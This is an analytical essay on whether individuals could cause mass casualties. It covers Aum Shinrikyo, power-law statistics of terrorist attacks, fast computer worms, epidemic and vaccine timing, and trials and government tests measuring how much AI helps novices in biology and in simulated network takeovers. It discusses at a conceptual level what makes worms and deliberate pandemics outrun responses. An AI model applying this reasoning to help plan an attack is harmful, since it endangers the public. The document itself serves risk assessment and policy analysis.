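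Police pressure may instead explain why the Tokyo attack did not kill more people. The sect expected a raid and made its sarin in a hurry, so the sarin was impure. If purer sarin would have killed many more people, the police investigation saved lives even though it was slow. But the sect seems to have attacked because it expected the raid, so the same pressure may also have led to deaths.

A simpler possibility is that the sect chose its weapons badly. Stratfor (2018), a commercial intelligence firm, observed that Aum spent years and tens of millions of dollars with limited success, and that guns and explosives remain far cheaper and more effective for killing large numbers of people. This is partly true, but guns and explosives can't start an epidemic, so the comparison is little help in judging how bad a successful biological attack would be.

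The Strategist, however, concludes from Aum Shinrikyo's case that such weapons are within reach of groups outside government. In *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, Bleek concluded that repeated failure did not dissuade the sect. Its members had at least three years to correct their mistakes after their first attempt, and they kept trying until they had a chemical weapon that worked.

The reasons for the sect's failure matter because AI would help with some problems more than others. Written advice might not have helped much if the sect lacked hands-on laboratory skill. But if its biologist was working outside his field and didn't recognise that his product was harmless, an AI with expert knowledge could have told him. Danzig's account includes both problems, and there is no way to test which mattered more.

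### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Aum tried to build weapons that governments had developed in secret. Audrey Kurth Cronin, a security scholar, thinks commercial technologies have done more to arm terrorists. *Technology and Strategic Surprise* (Cronin 2020) distinguishes closed innovation, in which governments and elites control access to expensive systems such as nuclear weapons, from open innovation, in which ordinary people can buy a technology, tinker with it and find new uses. In her book *Power to the People*, she calls the result "lethal empowerment". The technologies most likely to spread to violent groups are cheap, simple, easy to carry and hide, and useful for many other purposes, and they are usually not the newest.

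Cronin's main example is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 as a safer explosive for mining and construction. Others soon copied it, and in Oregon anyone could buy it for 36 cents a pound. By her account, dynamite set off the first global wave of modern terrorism, in which anarchists and revolutionaries killed or injured thousands of civilians and assassinated presidents, prime ministers and monarchs. Cheap newspapers and telegraph cables carried reports of each bombing around the world, which helped inspire more.

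Governments were slow to regulate dynamite. In *Roundtable XII-14* (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), a discussion of Cronin's book, Boyd Brown noted that they were reluctant to restrict something so useful to railways and mines, even after a series of accidents and attacks. Britain passed its Explosive Substances Act in 1883, 16 years after Nobel's patent, and the United States had no permanent federal licensing of explosives until 1970. Countries could take decades to act because a bomb killed only a few people at a time.

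The Kalashnikov rifle, or AK-47, began as a closed technology. The Soviet Union adopted it in the late 1940s and kept it secret even from its allies, then exported it widely from the later 1950s and helped other countries make it. In the same roundtable, Brown cites Cronin's figures showing that rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against governments between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. Cronin does not claim that the rifle alone explains the change, and such a claim would be hard to defend because European empires were collapsing in those years and the superpowers were arming rebels on several continents.

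Deborah Avant, another reviewer, objected that Cronin treats states as the source of order and pays too little attention to what technology lets states do to people. She added that the features that make a technology attractive to terrorists also make it useful to everyone else. Her second point helps explain why governments were so slow to act on dynamite, and it also applies to AI.

Dynamite and the Kalashnikov spread lethal power to small groups without enabling any of them to destroy a society. But an attack's political effects can be much larger than its direct death toll. In June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife with an ordinary pistol, and within six weeks the great powers of Europe were at war. Millions of people died because of how governments responded, whereas the constraint D(R) < L assumes that a response limits the damage.

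### How large terrorist attacks get

Individual cases can mislead, so it helps to look at all of them together. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, found that the severity of attacks since 1968 follows a single pattern, with no break between ordinary attacks and the worst ones. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used similar data to ask whether the September 2001 attack was an outlier.

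Their database covers 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. About 8 per cent killed at least ten people. Above that level the data fit a power law, in which the share of attacks that kill at least x people is proportional to

x^−1.4

An attack ten times as deadly is therefore about 25 times rarer. If 8 per cent of attacks kill at least ten people, about 0.3 per cent kill at least 100, and roughly one in 7,600 kills at least 1,000. In a distribution like this, the average death toll is a poor guide to the worst.

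Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of an attack as deadly as the one in New York. They removed that attack from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the rest, fitted a curve to each and calculated how often such an attack would occur. The chance over the whole 40 years was between 11 and 35 per cent, depending on the type of curve. By these estimates the New York attack was not very unlikely, even though it was nearly six times as deadly as the next largest, a truck bombing in Iraq in 2007 that killed about 500 people.

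Using only attacks before 1998 gave a similar result, so the risk of a very large attack does not seem to have changed much over those decades. This agrees with Hanson's doubt that individuals and small groups have been growing steadily more destructive. Chemical and biological attacks had a heavier tail than others, meaning a larger share of them were very deadly, but they were too rare to add much to the total risk.

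If the power law held up to a million deaths, the chance of at least one such attack in 40 years would be roughly one in 10,000. But this estimate extends the curve to attacks 2,000 times as deadly as any used to fit it. Clauset and Woodard could not tell the power law apart from two other curves that fall faster at the extreme, and any curve fitted to bombings and shootings is a poor guide to the risk from a weapon that spreads by itself.

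Forecasts were vague even for attacks of a size that had already occurred. Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack on the scale of September 2001 between 2012 and 2021 at anywhere from 4 to 94 per cent, depending on the curve they fitted to the data and the number of attacks they assumed each year. No such attack occurred. Their journal published several responses titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"* (2014). One pointed out that the rate of terrorism can change greatly within a few years, which makes any such forecast fragile.

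Another response in the same discussion used US presidential assassinations as a historical comparison. In 1864, someone relying only on past data would have expected none in the next 40 years, because no president had ever been assassinated. Assassins then killed Abraham Lincoln in 1865, James Garfield in 1881 and William McKinley in 1901.

### What the past leaves open

As with the nuclear record, a period without an attack is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the chance of an attack that killed a million people had been 2 per cent in every year from 1968 to 2007, there would still have been about a 45 per cent chance of seeing none. The reassuring figure of one in 10,000 comes from the shape of the curve, not from the 40 years without such an attack.

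There is hardly any record for the weapons that matter most. Bleek counts Aum's programme and the 2001 letters as the only two known efforts outside government to make and spread biological weapons of this kind. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* says that, with so few cases, Aum is a key source of evidence about the risk. If Aum had chosen different bacteria in 1993, historians might have a very different idea of how hard bioterrorism is.

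The known attacks are also a biased sample. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025, authorities foiled 68 per cent of terrorist plots by adults and 97 per cent of plots that involved a minor. A list of completed attacks leaves these out, so plots seem to be stopped less often than they are. Nobody can count the people who gave up before anyone noticed them. Terrorism databases also omit many killings without a clear political motive, and the FBI never found one for the Las Vegas shooting.

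People can study the history of terrorism only if terrorists have not destroyed civilisation, so they would find no attack that destroyed civilisation in their past whether the danger had been tiny or they had been lucky. Because of this survivorship bias, survival alone is weak evidence that the danger was small, though the bias doesn't show that the danger was large.

Clauset and Woodard did not distinguish between lone attackers and organisations, and they said that technology and politics would probably change the pattern in the long run. In the period their figures cover, an attacker who wanted more skill usually had to study for years or recruit somebody who had. AI might make both unnecessary, which would weaken the trade-off between staying hidden and doing more damage. The attacker would still have to obtain and handle the materials himself.

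## How fast attacks spread compared with how fast responses arrive

The driver in Nice and the gunman in Las Vegas could kill only for as long as they kept driving or shooting. A computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next, keeps spreading without further help from whoever released it, and so does an infectious disease. Each infected machine or person infects others, so the harm multiplies until it runs out of targets or somebody stops it. If one person's attack ever outruns everyone else's response, it will probably spread this way.

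### How a worm grows

In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through web servers that ran Microsoft software. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a simple model to its growth. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and let K be the number of others that each infected machine finds per hour at the start. The worm picks its targets at random, so as it spreads, more and more of its attempts land on machines that already have it. The infected share therefore grows at the rate

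da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

and at time t it is

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

where T is the moment when the worm has reached half of the machines. This is the logistic curve, which also describes a disease in a population where anyone is equally likely to infect anyone else.

For Code Red, K was about 1.8, meaning that each infected server initially infected about 1.8 others an hour. At that rate, the worm has reached fewer than one in 1,000 vulnerable servers four hours before it reaches half of them, about 3 per cent two hours before, and 97 per cent two hours after. An administrator who waits until the problem is obvious therefore has very little time left to respond.

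Repairing vulnerable machines protects them and also slows a worm, because its random attempts find fewer targets. When Code Red became active again on 1 August, its initial rate of spread, K, had fallen to about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that administrators had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in the 11 days between the two outbreaks.

They also noticed that a worm spends most of its time infecting the first 10,000 or so machines. A worm's author could skip that stage by listing vulnerable machines in advance. They predicted that such a worm might infect most of its possible targets in a few minutes to an hour, and that one with a complete list would need only tens of seconds, too fast for any human response. Two years later, Staniford and three colleagues decided that even these estimated times were far too long. In a simulation quoted in the blog post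 *The math behind Flash Worms*, a worm reached 95 per cent of a million machines in about half a second.

### Ten minutes in January 2003

A real worm confirmed the first prediction within months. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread early on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) reported that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red.

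At its initial pace, the Slammer worm would have spread from one machine to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. It actually took about three minutes to reach its full rate of sending out copies, and then slowed down because its own traffic clogged the networks it was using. It still infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. In *Slammer Worm Dissection*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) counted about 75,000 infected machines and thought there were more.

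Within an hour, which is quick by ordinary standards, many network operators were blocking Slammer's traffic. This relieved the congestion but saved hardly any machines, because the worm had already infected almost all that it could. Blocking was also unusually practical, because the traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. If the worm had travelled the way ordinary web pages do, blocking it could have done more harm than the worm itself. Moore and colleagues thought that if Slammer had stopped spreading after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to work out what had happened, and might never have found some of the infected machines.

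The attacker also went unpunished. Nobody claimed responsibility, and investigators never found the first infected machine. Much of the code came from a published example, so it gave few clues to the author, whose skills were decent but unremarkable.

### Why fast worms have not caused mass death

Slammer did harm only by congesting networks, as it contained no instructions to destroy anything. The congestion led to cancelled flights and disabled cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre in Washington state. Moore and colleagues expected that a destructive worm, or one that used a more widespread flaw, would have been far worse.

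In June 2017, hackers whom the American and British governments later identified as Russian military officers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It scrambled the contents of computers so that victims could not recover them even if they paid the ransom, and it quickly spread to companies far outside Ukraine. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

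One of the victims was the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days while handling much of the cargo by hand. The worm had wiped all but one copy of the data the company needed to rebuild its network. That copy, in Ghana, survived only because a power cut had disconnected the office there.

A worm can therefore spread faster than anyone can react and still do far less damage than a society can absorb. It can infect only machines that share a flaw, and it mostly destroys data, which people can often restore or do without for a while. These limits offer less protection where computers run something that people need to stay alive. A worm that shut down electricity or water for weeks could kill many people, and Slammer and NotPetya are little help in estimating how many.

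### Installing the fix before the attack

Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw that Slammer exploited six months before the worm spread, and about three months before NotPetya, it had fixed the best-known flaw which that worm used. Many organisations had not installed these fixes. NotPetya could also steal passwords from one machine to get into others, so it infected some machines that had the fix.

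The security firm Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54 per cent of flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and that the median time to do so was 32 days. The two studies cover different flaws, but together they suggest that many organisations stay exposed for weeks after attacks begin. In 2001, administrators fixed over half of the servers vulnerable to the Code Red worm in 11 days, but they had just seen the damage it could do.

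AI can help people write both attacks and fixes, but it is less help to a hospital that has to test a fix on old equipment and find a quiet hour to restart its computers. Moore and colleagues concluded from the Slammer worm that defences against such worms would have to work automatically, because no administrator could respond in time. Automatic updates partly meet this need, but anyone who controls the update system can use it to attack, as the NotPetya hackers did.

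### When an epidemic outruns a vaccine

Epidemics spread more slowly than computer worms, and vaccines take longer to develop than software fixes. But when a vaccine comes too late, people die, whereas an infected computer can be restored by reinstalling its software.

Suppose that officials detect an outbreak when 100 people have been infected, that cases double every ten days, and that a vaccine is ready 100 days later. The number of cases by then is

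100 × 2^(100/10) = 102,400

If cases double every three days instead, there is time for 33 doublings, and the same formula gives more than 800 billion cases, about a hundred times the world's population. A real epidemic would slow down as it ran out of people to infect, just as Code Red ran out of servers, and the vaccine would arrive after most of the infections had happened.

| Doubling time | Cases after 50 days | Cases after 100 days | Cases after 200 days |
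|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 320 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| 10 days | 3,200 | 102,400 | about 105 million |
| 3 days | about 10 million | Epidemic saturates first | Epidemic saturates first |

Slowing the spread can help as much as speeding up the vaccine. If isolating patients stretched the doubling time from ten days to 20, 100 cases would grow to 3,200 after 100 days, the same number as if the vaccine had come in half the time. Earlier detection also helps. With a ten-day doubling time, finding the outbreak at ten cases instead of 100 gives officials an extra 33 days.

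The calculation ignores the fact that real epidemics usually slow down long before they have infected everyone, because people who are afraid of a disease avoid one another and those who recover are often immune for a while. It also ignores the delay between a vaccine being ready on day 100 and people being protected by it. Factories have to make the vaccine, health workers have to give it to people, and the recipients' bodies then need a week or more to respond.

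### How long vaccines take

Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine on 16 March, and Britain became the first country to authorise a fully tested one on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared. By then the official death toll was about 1.5 million. Giving half the world's population a first dose took nearly another year.

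Designing the vaccine was the fastest step. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on preventing the misuse of biotechnology, wrote in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022) that scientists can now design a vaccine of this kind within 24 hours of reading a virus's genome. If he is right, an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would save at most a day. To save months, it would have to shorten testing, manufacturing or distribution.

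Under the 100 Days Mission, governments and health organisations aim to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. In January 2026 this target was "not yet achievable in many areas", according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Several of the largest donors had cut funding during 2025, with treatments hit hardest, and the systems for starting a response quickly remained largely untested. The Secretariat hopes AI will speed up the discovery of vaccines and drugs, but warns that it could also help somebody create a new pathogen.

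Recent Ebola outbreaks show how much the wait for a vaccine depends on preparation. Each of these times runs from the official start of the outbreak to a step in vaccine testing, when the vaccine is still some way from being known to work.

| Outbreak | Step | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| West Africa, 2014–15 | Doses arrived for a large trial | About 7 months |
| Uganda, 2022 | Doses arrived for a trial | 79 days |
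| Uganda, 2025 | Trial began | 4 days |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo, 2026 | Trial of a vaccine made for this virus began | 199 days |

During Uganda's 2022 Ebola outbreak, candidate vaccines for a trial arrived in a record 79 days, according to Africa Global Village's *Ebola trial candidate vaccines arrive in Uganda in record 79 days*. The same species of Ebola virus returned to Uganda in January 2025. By then, researchers had written a trial plan and trained the staff during the earlier outbreak, and the doses were already in the country, as Zawya's *Groundbreaking Ebola vaccination trial launches today in Uganda* reports.

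The 2026 Ebola outbreak came from Bundibugyo virus, a rarer species with no approved vaccine. The first vaccine designed for it entered a trial of whether it works on 30 November 2026. allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026) reports that doctors in the Congo had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths by then. The maker had produced about 620,000 doses, so manufacturing does not seem to have been the main obstacle. But the researchers first had to test the vaccine on animals and on small groups of healthy people, and they had less help than in earlier outbreaks. A former associate director of the American government division that had helped run the West African trials told WXXI News that the division no longer existed (*What will it take to get a vaccine for the Ebola strain*, 2026).

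Governments could skip some of these steps in a worse emergency, and they have already relaxed them a little. In August the Congo received 50,000 doses of a vaccine against a different Ebola species for its health workers, although nobody knew whether it would protect them, as allAfrica's *DRC Gets 70,000 Ervebo Vaccine Doses As Bundibugyo Outbreak Worsens* explains. But a useless or harmful vaccine could waste months and make people distrust the next one.

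### The same outbreak as a test of the model

The Bundibugyo outbreak is also a real example of exponential growth. Cases doubled about every ten days at first, the same rate as in the worked example (Ebengo, Akilimali and colleagues, 2026, *Early epidemiological and spatial assessment of the Bundibugyo virus outbreak 2026*).

Detection was slow because laboratories used tests for another Ebola species, which came back negative, and doctors could easily mistake the early symptoms for malaria. The first confirmed death was on 20 April, but nobody identified the virus until 15 May. Kresge, Kinzelmann and Kew report in *Ebola outbreak likely started months ago, spread undetected in Africa* that five days later the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted almost 600 suspected cases. If cases doubled every ten days, one infection would take about 92 days to become 600, which would put the first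 infection in mid-February. ERR Novaator's *Kesk-Aafrika ebolapuhang möllas varjatult mitmeid kuid* reports that geneticists who compared virus samples dated the start of the outbreak to January or February, though they had too few samples to be sure.

After that, the simple model fails badly. If cases had kept doubling every ten days, there would have been about 200,000 by 12 August. There were 4,665 confirmed cases, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). By the end of November the model gives more than 400 million cases, several times the country's population. Instead, confirmed cases rose by about 4,100 in the 55 days to 6 October and by about 3,400 in the next 55 days, so the epidemic, though terrible, was no longer growing exponentially.

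The official figures miss many cases. Of the 372 deaths reported in the latest WHO update in early October, 264 happened outside treatment centres, and a shortage of tests can make an epidemic look steadier than it is. Even so, under-counting is unlikely to explain a gap of this size. Health workers or people's own caution slowed the disease in the Congo without a vaccine made for it. Uganda stopped its own outbreak of the same virus after authorities "moved fast" to control the spread, according to Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026).

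Older methods, such as isolating patients and tracing their contacts, can begin within days, without waiting for a vaccine. They work well against Ebola because it spreads through the body fluids of people who are usually visibly ill. They are much less effective against an airborne virus that spreads from people who feel well.

### Fast and stealthy pandemics

Esvelt worries about two kinds of deliberate pandemic, which he calls "wildfire" and "stealth". A wildfire pandemic spreads too quickly to be stopped in time, even though everyone can see it. His example is Omicron, the variant of the COVID-19 virus that scientists in South Africa sequenced in November 2021. Within 100 days it had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe. A virus released in several places at once could spread even faster, and Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that a vaccine approved in 100 days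 would then be "much too slow".

In the model, starting with more cases has the same effect as starting earlier. Ten separate outbreaks are about 3.3 doublings ahead of one, which is a lead of 33 days if cases double every ten days but only ten days if they double every three. This helps an attacker a good deal, though less than using a fast-spreading virus does.

Omicron's speed somewhat overstates how fast a much deadlier virus would spread, because people had largely stopped trying to avoid infection. Omicron was milder than earlier variants, many people had already been vaccinated or infected, and much of the public was tired of restrictions. People would try much harder to avoid a virus that killed a third of those it infected.

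If people stayed at home out of fear, fewer would be infected, but society would also be able to absorb fewer losses. Esvelt worries that the workers who supply food, water and electricity might stay at home too, and that society could then collapse even though most people had not caught the disease. He estimates that about 10 per cent of Americans do work of this kind, including health care.

A stealth pandemic spreads widely before anyone notices it. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, spread for decades before doctors noticed the disease in 1981, because infected people usually feel well for years. Esvelt imagines a similar pathogen that infects most of humanity before anyone becomes visibly ill. Developing vaccines faster would not help until someone detected the pathogen, so detection would take up nearly all of the reaction time.

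The danger of an infection that spreads before causing symptoms depends on how quickly the number of people infected doubles. Starting from one person, an infection that doubled every two months and caused no symptoms for five years would reach about a billion people before the first of them fell ill. If it doubled once a year, it would reach 32. Regular genetic testing of sewage or travellers could reveal the faster-spreading infection years before any doctor saw a patient.

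### Are biological weapons too slow?

"Bioweapons are slow," a reader objected in reply to the online essay *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* The essay argues that governments must stop cheap weapons of mass destruction from spreading. The reader could not imagine any weapon that would let a terrorist cell defeat an army, short of a superintelligent AI with advanced nanotechnology, though he accepted that a handful of people could harm even the strongest.

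This is surely right about war. An army under biological attack would have weeks to hit back, and the disease would probably reach the attacker's own side. Esvelt agrees that such slow, indiscriminate weapons are useless to states. But someone who simply wants a great many people to die doesn't have to defeat an army or worry about what happens to their own side.

A slow attack gives others time to stop it only if they notice it and have something that works against it. Esvelt's best-known invention, the gene drive, meets both conditions. A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that spreads through a wild species as the animals breed. It takes many generations to spread, genetic tests can easily find it, and a second gene drive can overwrite it. Esvelt told no one about the idea until he was confident that it favoured defence.

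HIV meets neither condition well. It has spread slowly compared with influenza, and researchers have known about AIDS for more than 40 years. They have found drugs that control the infection but still have no vaccine, and by Esvelt's count the epidemic had killed 36 million people by 2022. Bundibugyo virus falls in between. It went unnoticed for months and had no vaccine, but health workers already knew how to stop Ebola from passing between people, and the virus did not spread far where they could do so in time.

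A slow epidemic also gives people time to learn how the disease spreads and reorganise their lives around it, even without medicine. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in the 14th century, far more than the 15 per cent in Bostrom's definition of devastation, and most of the kingdoms survived. But most of their subjects grew food near where they lived and had no power grid to keep running.

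Esvelt did not think that the collapse of civilisation was "even especially likely". In 2022, he believed that nobody had publicly identified a virus that a terrorist could count on to start a new pandemic. He feared that researchers would eventually publish one, and that thousands of people would already have the skill to use it.

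## What tests and forecasts say about AI's help to a lone attacker

A method of killing many people becomes more dangerous as more people become able to use it, and Amodei fears that AI will enable people who have the motive but lack the skill. Researchers call this kind of help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it. They measure it by comparing volunteers who are given AI with volunteers who are not. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set harmless tasks that need similar skills, though they disagree about how similar the skills are.

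### Biology problems on a computer

AI has helped beginners most with work they can do at a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave difficult problems relevant to biological weapons to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. For each problem, a participant had either the internet alone or the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. People with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

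Experts had also tried four of the eight problem sets, and beginners with LLMs beat them on three. But the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The LLMs often scored higher alone than when beginners used them, so someone who learned to use them better could presumably get more help than these beginners did.

Ten people did all the written and multiple-choice problems, so those results depend heavily on a few individuals. The participants also knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A larger weakness, for judging the danger, is that answering a laboratory problem correctly doesn't show that someone could do the work in a laboratory.

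### Beginners in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 beginners for an experiment in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and LLMs, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous answers switched off.

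Over eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks modelled on rebuilding a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Staff gave participants goals, safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included useless ones. The people judging the results did not know which participants had used LLMs.

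| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 62.5% | 79.7% |

On the main test, one fewer person succeeded in the group with LLMs than in the group without them. So few people finished that the trial could not have revealed much. Hong and colleagues had assumed, when planning it, that 18.8 per cent would succeed without LLMs and 40.4 per cent with them. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

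LLMs seem to have helped people get started and make progress, even if they did not help more people finish. More people with LLMs learned to grow cells, though the difference was statistically significant only among those who attended nearly all the sessions. The researchers also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so LLMs could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was. If 1.4 times as many people had the means to cause mass harm, the yearly risk would also be about 1.4 times as high, as long as it was small. That is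 far less than the thousandfold increase in the earlier invented example, where AI gave the skill to everyone who asked.

About one beginner in 15 completed the core tasks without any AI. Experts had disagreed widely about how much beginners could do on their own, according to a post by one of the trial's authors published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants did not have to build a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the steps into a single project. But they had at most 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, and could not study in the evenings, while a determined attacker could spend a year on an attack.

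### Bad advice or unpractised hands

As with Aum Shinrikyo, it matters whether the beginners failed because they lacked practical skill or because they lacked good advice, since better AI would improve the advice more than the skill.

Some of the evidence suggests that practical skill was a limiting factor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells or what healthy ones look like. People who used LLMs more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, LLM users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without LLMs became more convinced that the models would have helped.

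But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice mattered too. They reviewed participants' lab notebooks and conversations with the LLMs, focusing on the DNA task. Before any lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection, which an LLM should be able to help with. The original analysis recorded that 56 people in the LLM group had requested the right pieces, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

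Rodriguez and colleagues counted 29 people who used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. Only 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. Another 31 used the wrong pieces or the wrong method. If good advice had let those 31 succeed at the same rate, about 13 more people would have completed the task, roughly doubling the total. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work.

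Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally that inexperience is a weak protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the beginners without AI learned to grow human cells, which people had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. The results on later tasks support it less, because most participants failed them.

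The trial does not show how much a 2026 model would help a beginner. Its upper limit of 2.62 applies to mid-2025 models used by people who were still learning how, and 40 per cent of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. But a better model might not improve results in the laboratory. The models in the trial already did very well on written tests, and most experts had wrongly expected this to make a large difference.

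Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. METR explains why such trials are rare. This one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. METR suggests repeating such trials about every six months. It also wants trials with experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to measure. Trials with experts may matter more, since someone who already knows how to work in a laboratory is better able to notice bad advice and use good advice.

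### Taking over a simulated network

An attacker who works entirely through a computer needs no manual skill, so researchers can test much more of the work directly. They can also test what the AI does by itself.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network of about 20 machines to test AI models. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

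AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely, because if both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45 per cent chance of success, each result on its own would be fairly ordinary. But the newer version also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. This attack targeted operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, so it is closer to the kind of attack that might endanger lives.

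These networks were easy targets. AISI told the models to attack and gave them network access at the start, so they did not have to break in. Nobody was defending the networks, the usual defensive software was missing, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

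Defenders would matter a great deal because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten independent attempts give about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. If each failure had a 50 per cent chance of alerting someone who then stopped the attacker permanently, the chance of ever succeeding would fall to about 46 per cent. Defenders with a good chance of noticing an attack can therefore make up for many weaknesses if they react before the next attempt.

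AISI also tracks the length of tasks that models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the tasks could no longer measure them properly. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI did not know whether this was a single jump or the beginning of a faster trend.

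Even so, taking over a small company's computers is far from a catastrophe. The tests show that one person could now direct work that used to take a skilled specialist days. They do not measure how much harm that person could do, which depends on what the computers control.

### Judging their own models

AI companies test their models against danger thresholds they set themselves. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version of that framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. Either is much harder than taking over an undefended network.

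Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known kinds of weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers helping teams with some resources and expertise make new weapons that could do far more damage than past disasters such as COVID-19. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

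CB-1 is the threshold closest to Amodei's fear about ordinary people. Anthropic's finding may seem to contradict the laboratory trial partly because Opus 5.5 is more than a year newer than most of the models in that trial. The two also answer different questions, since Hong and colleagues counted how many beginners succeeded, while a company has to judge what its model could help someone do and may prefer to assume the worst. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, noted that several companies added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make such weapons. That uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much the models would help.

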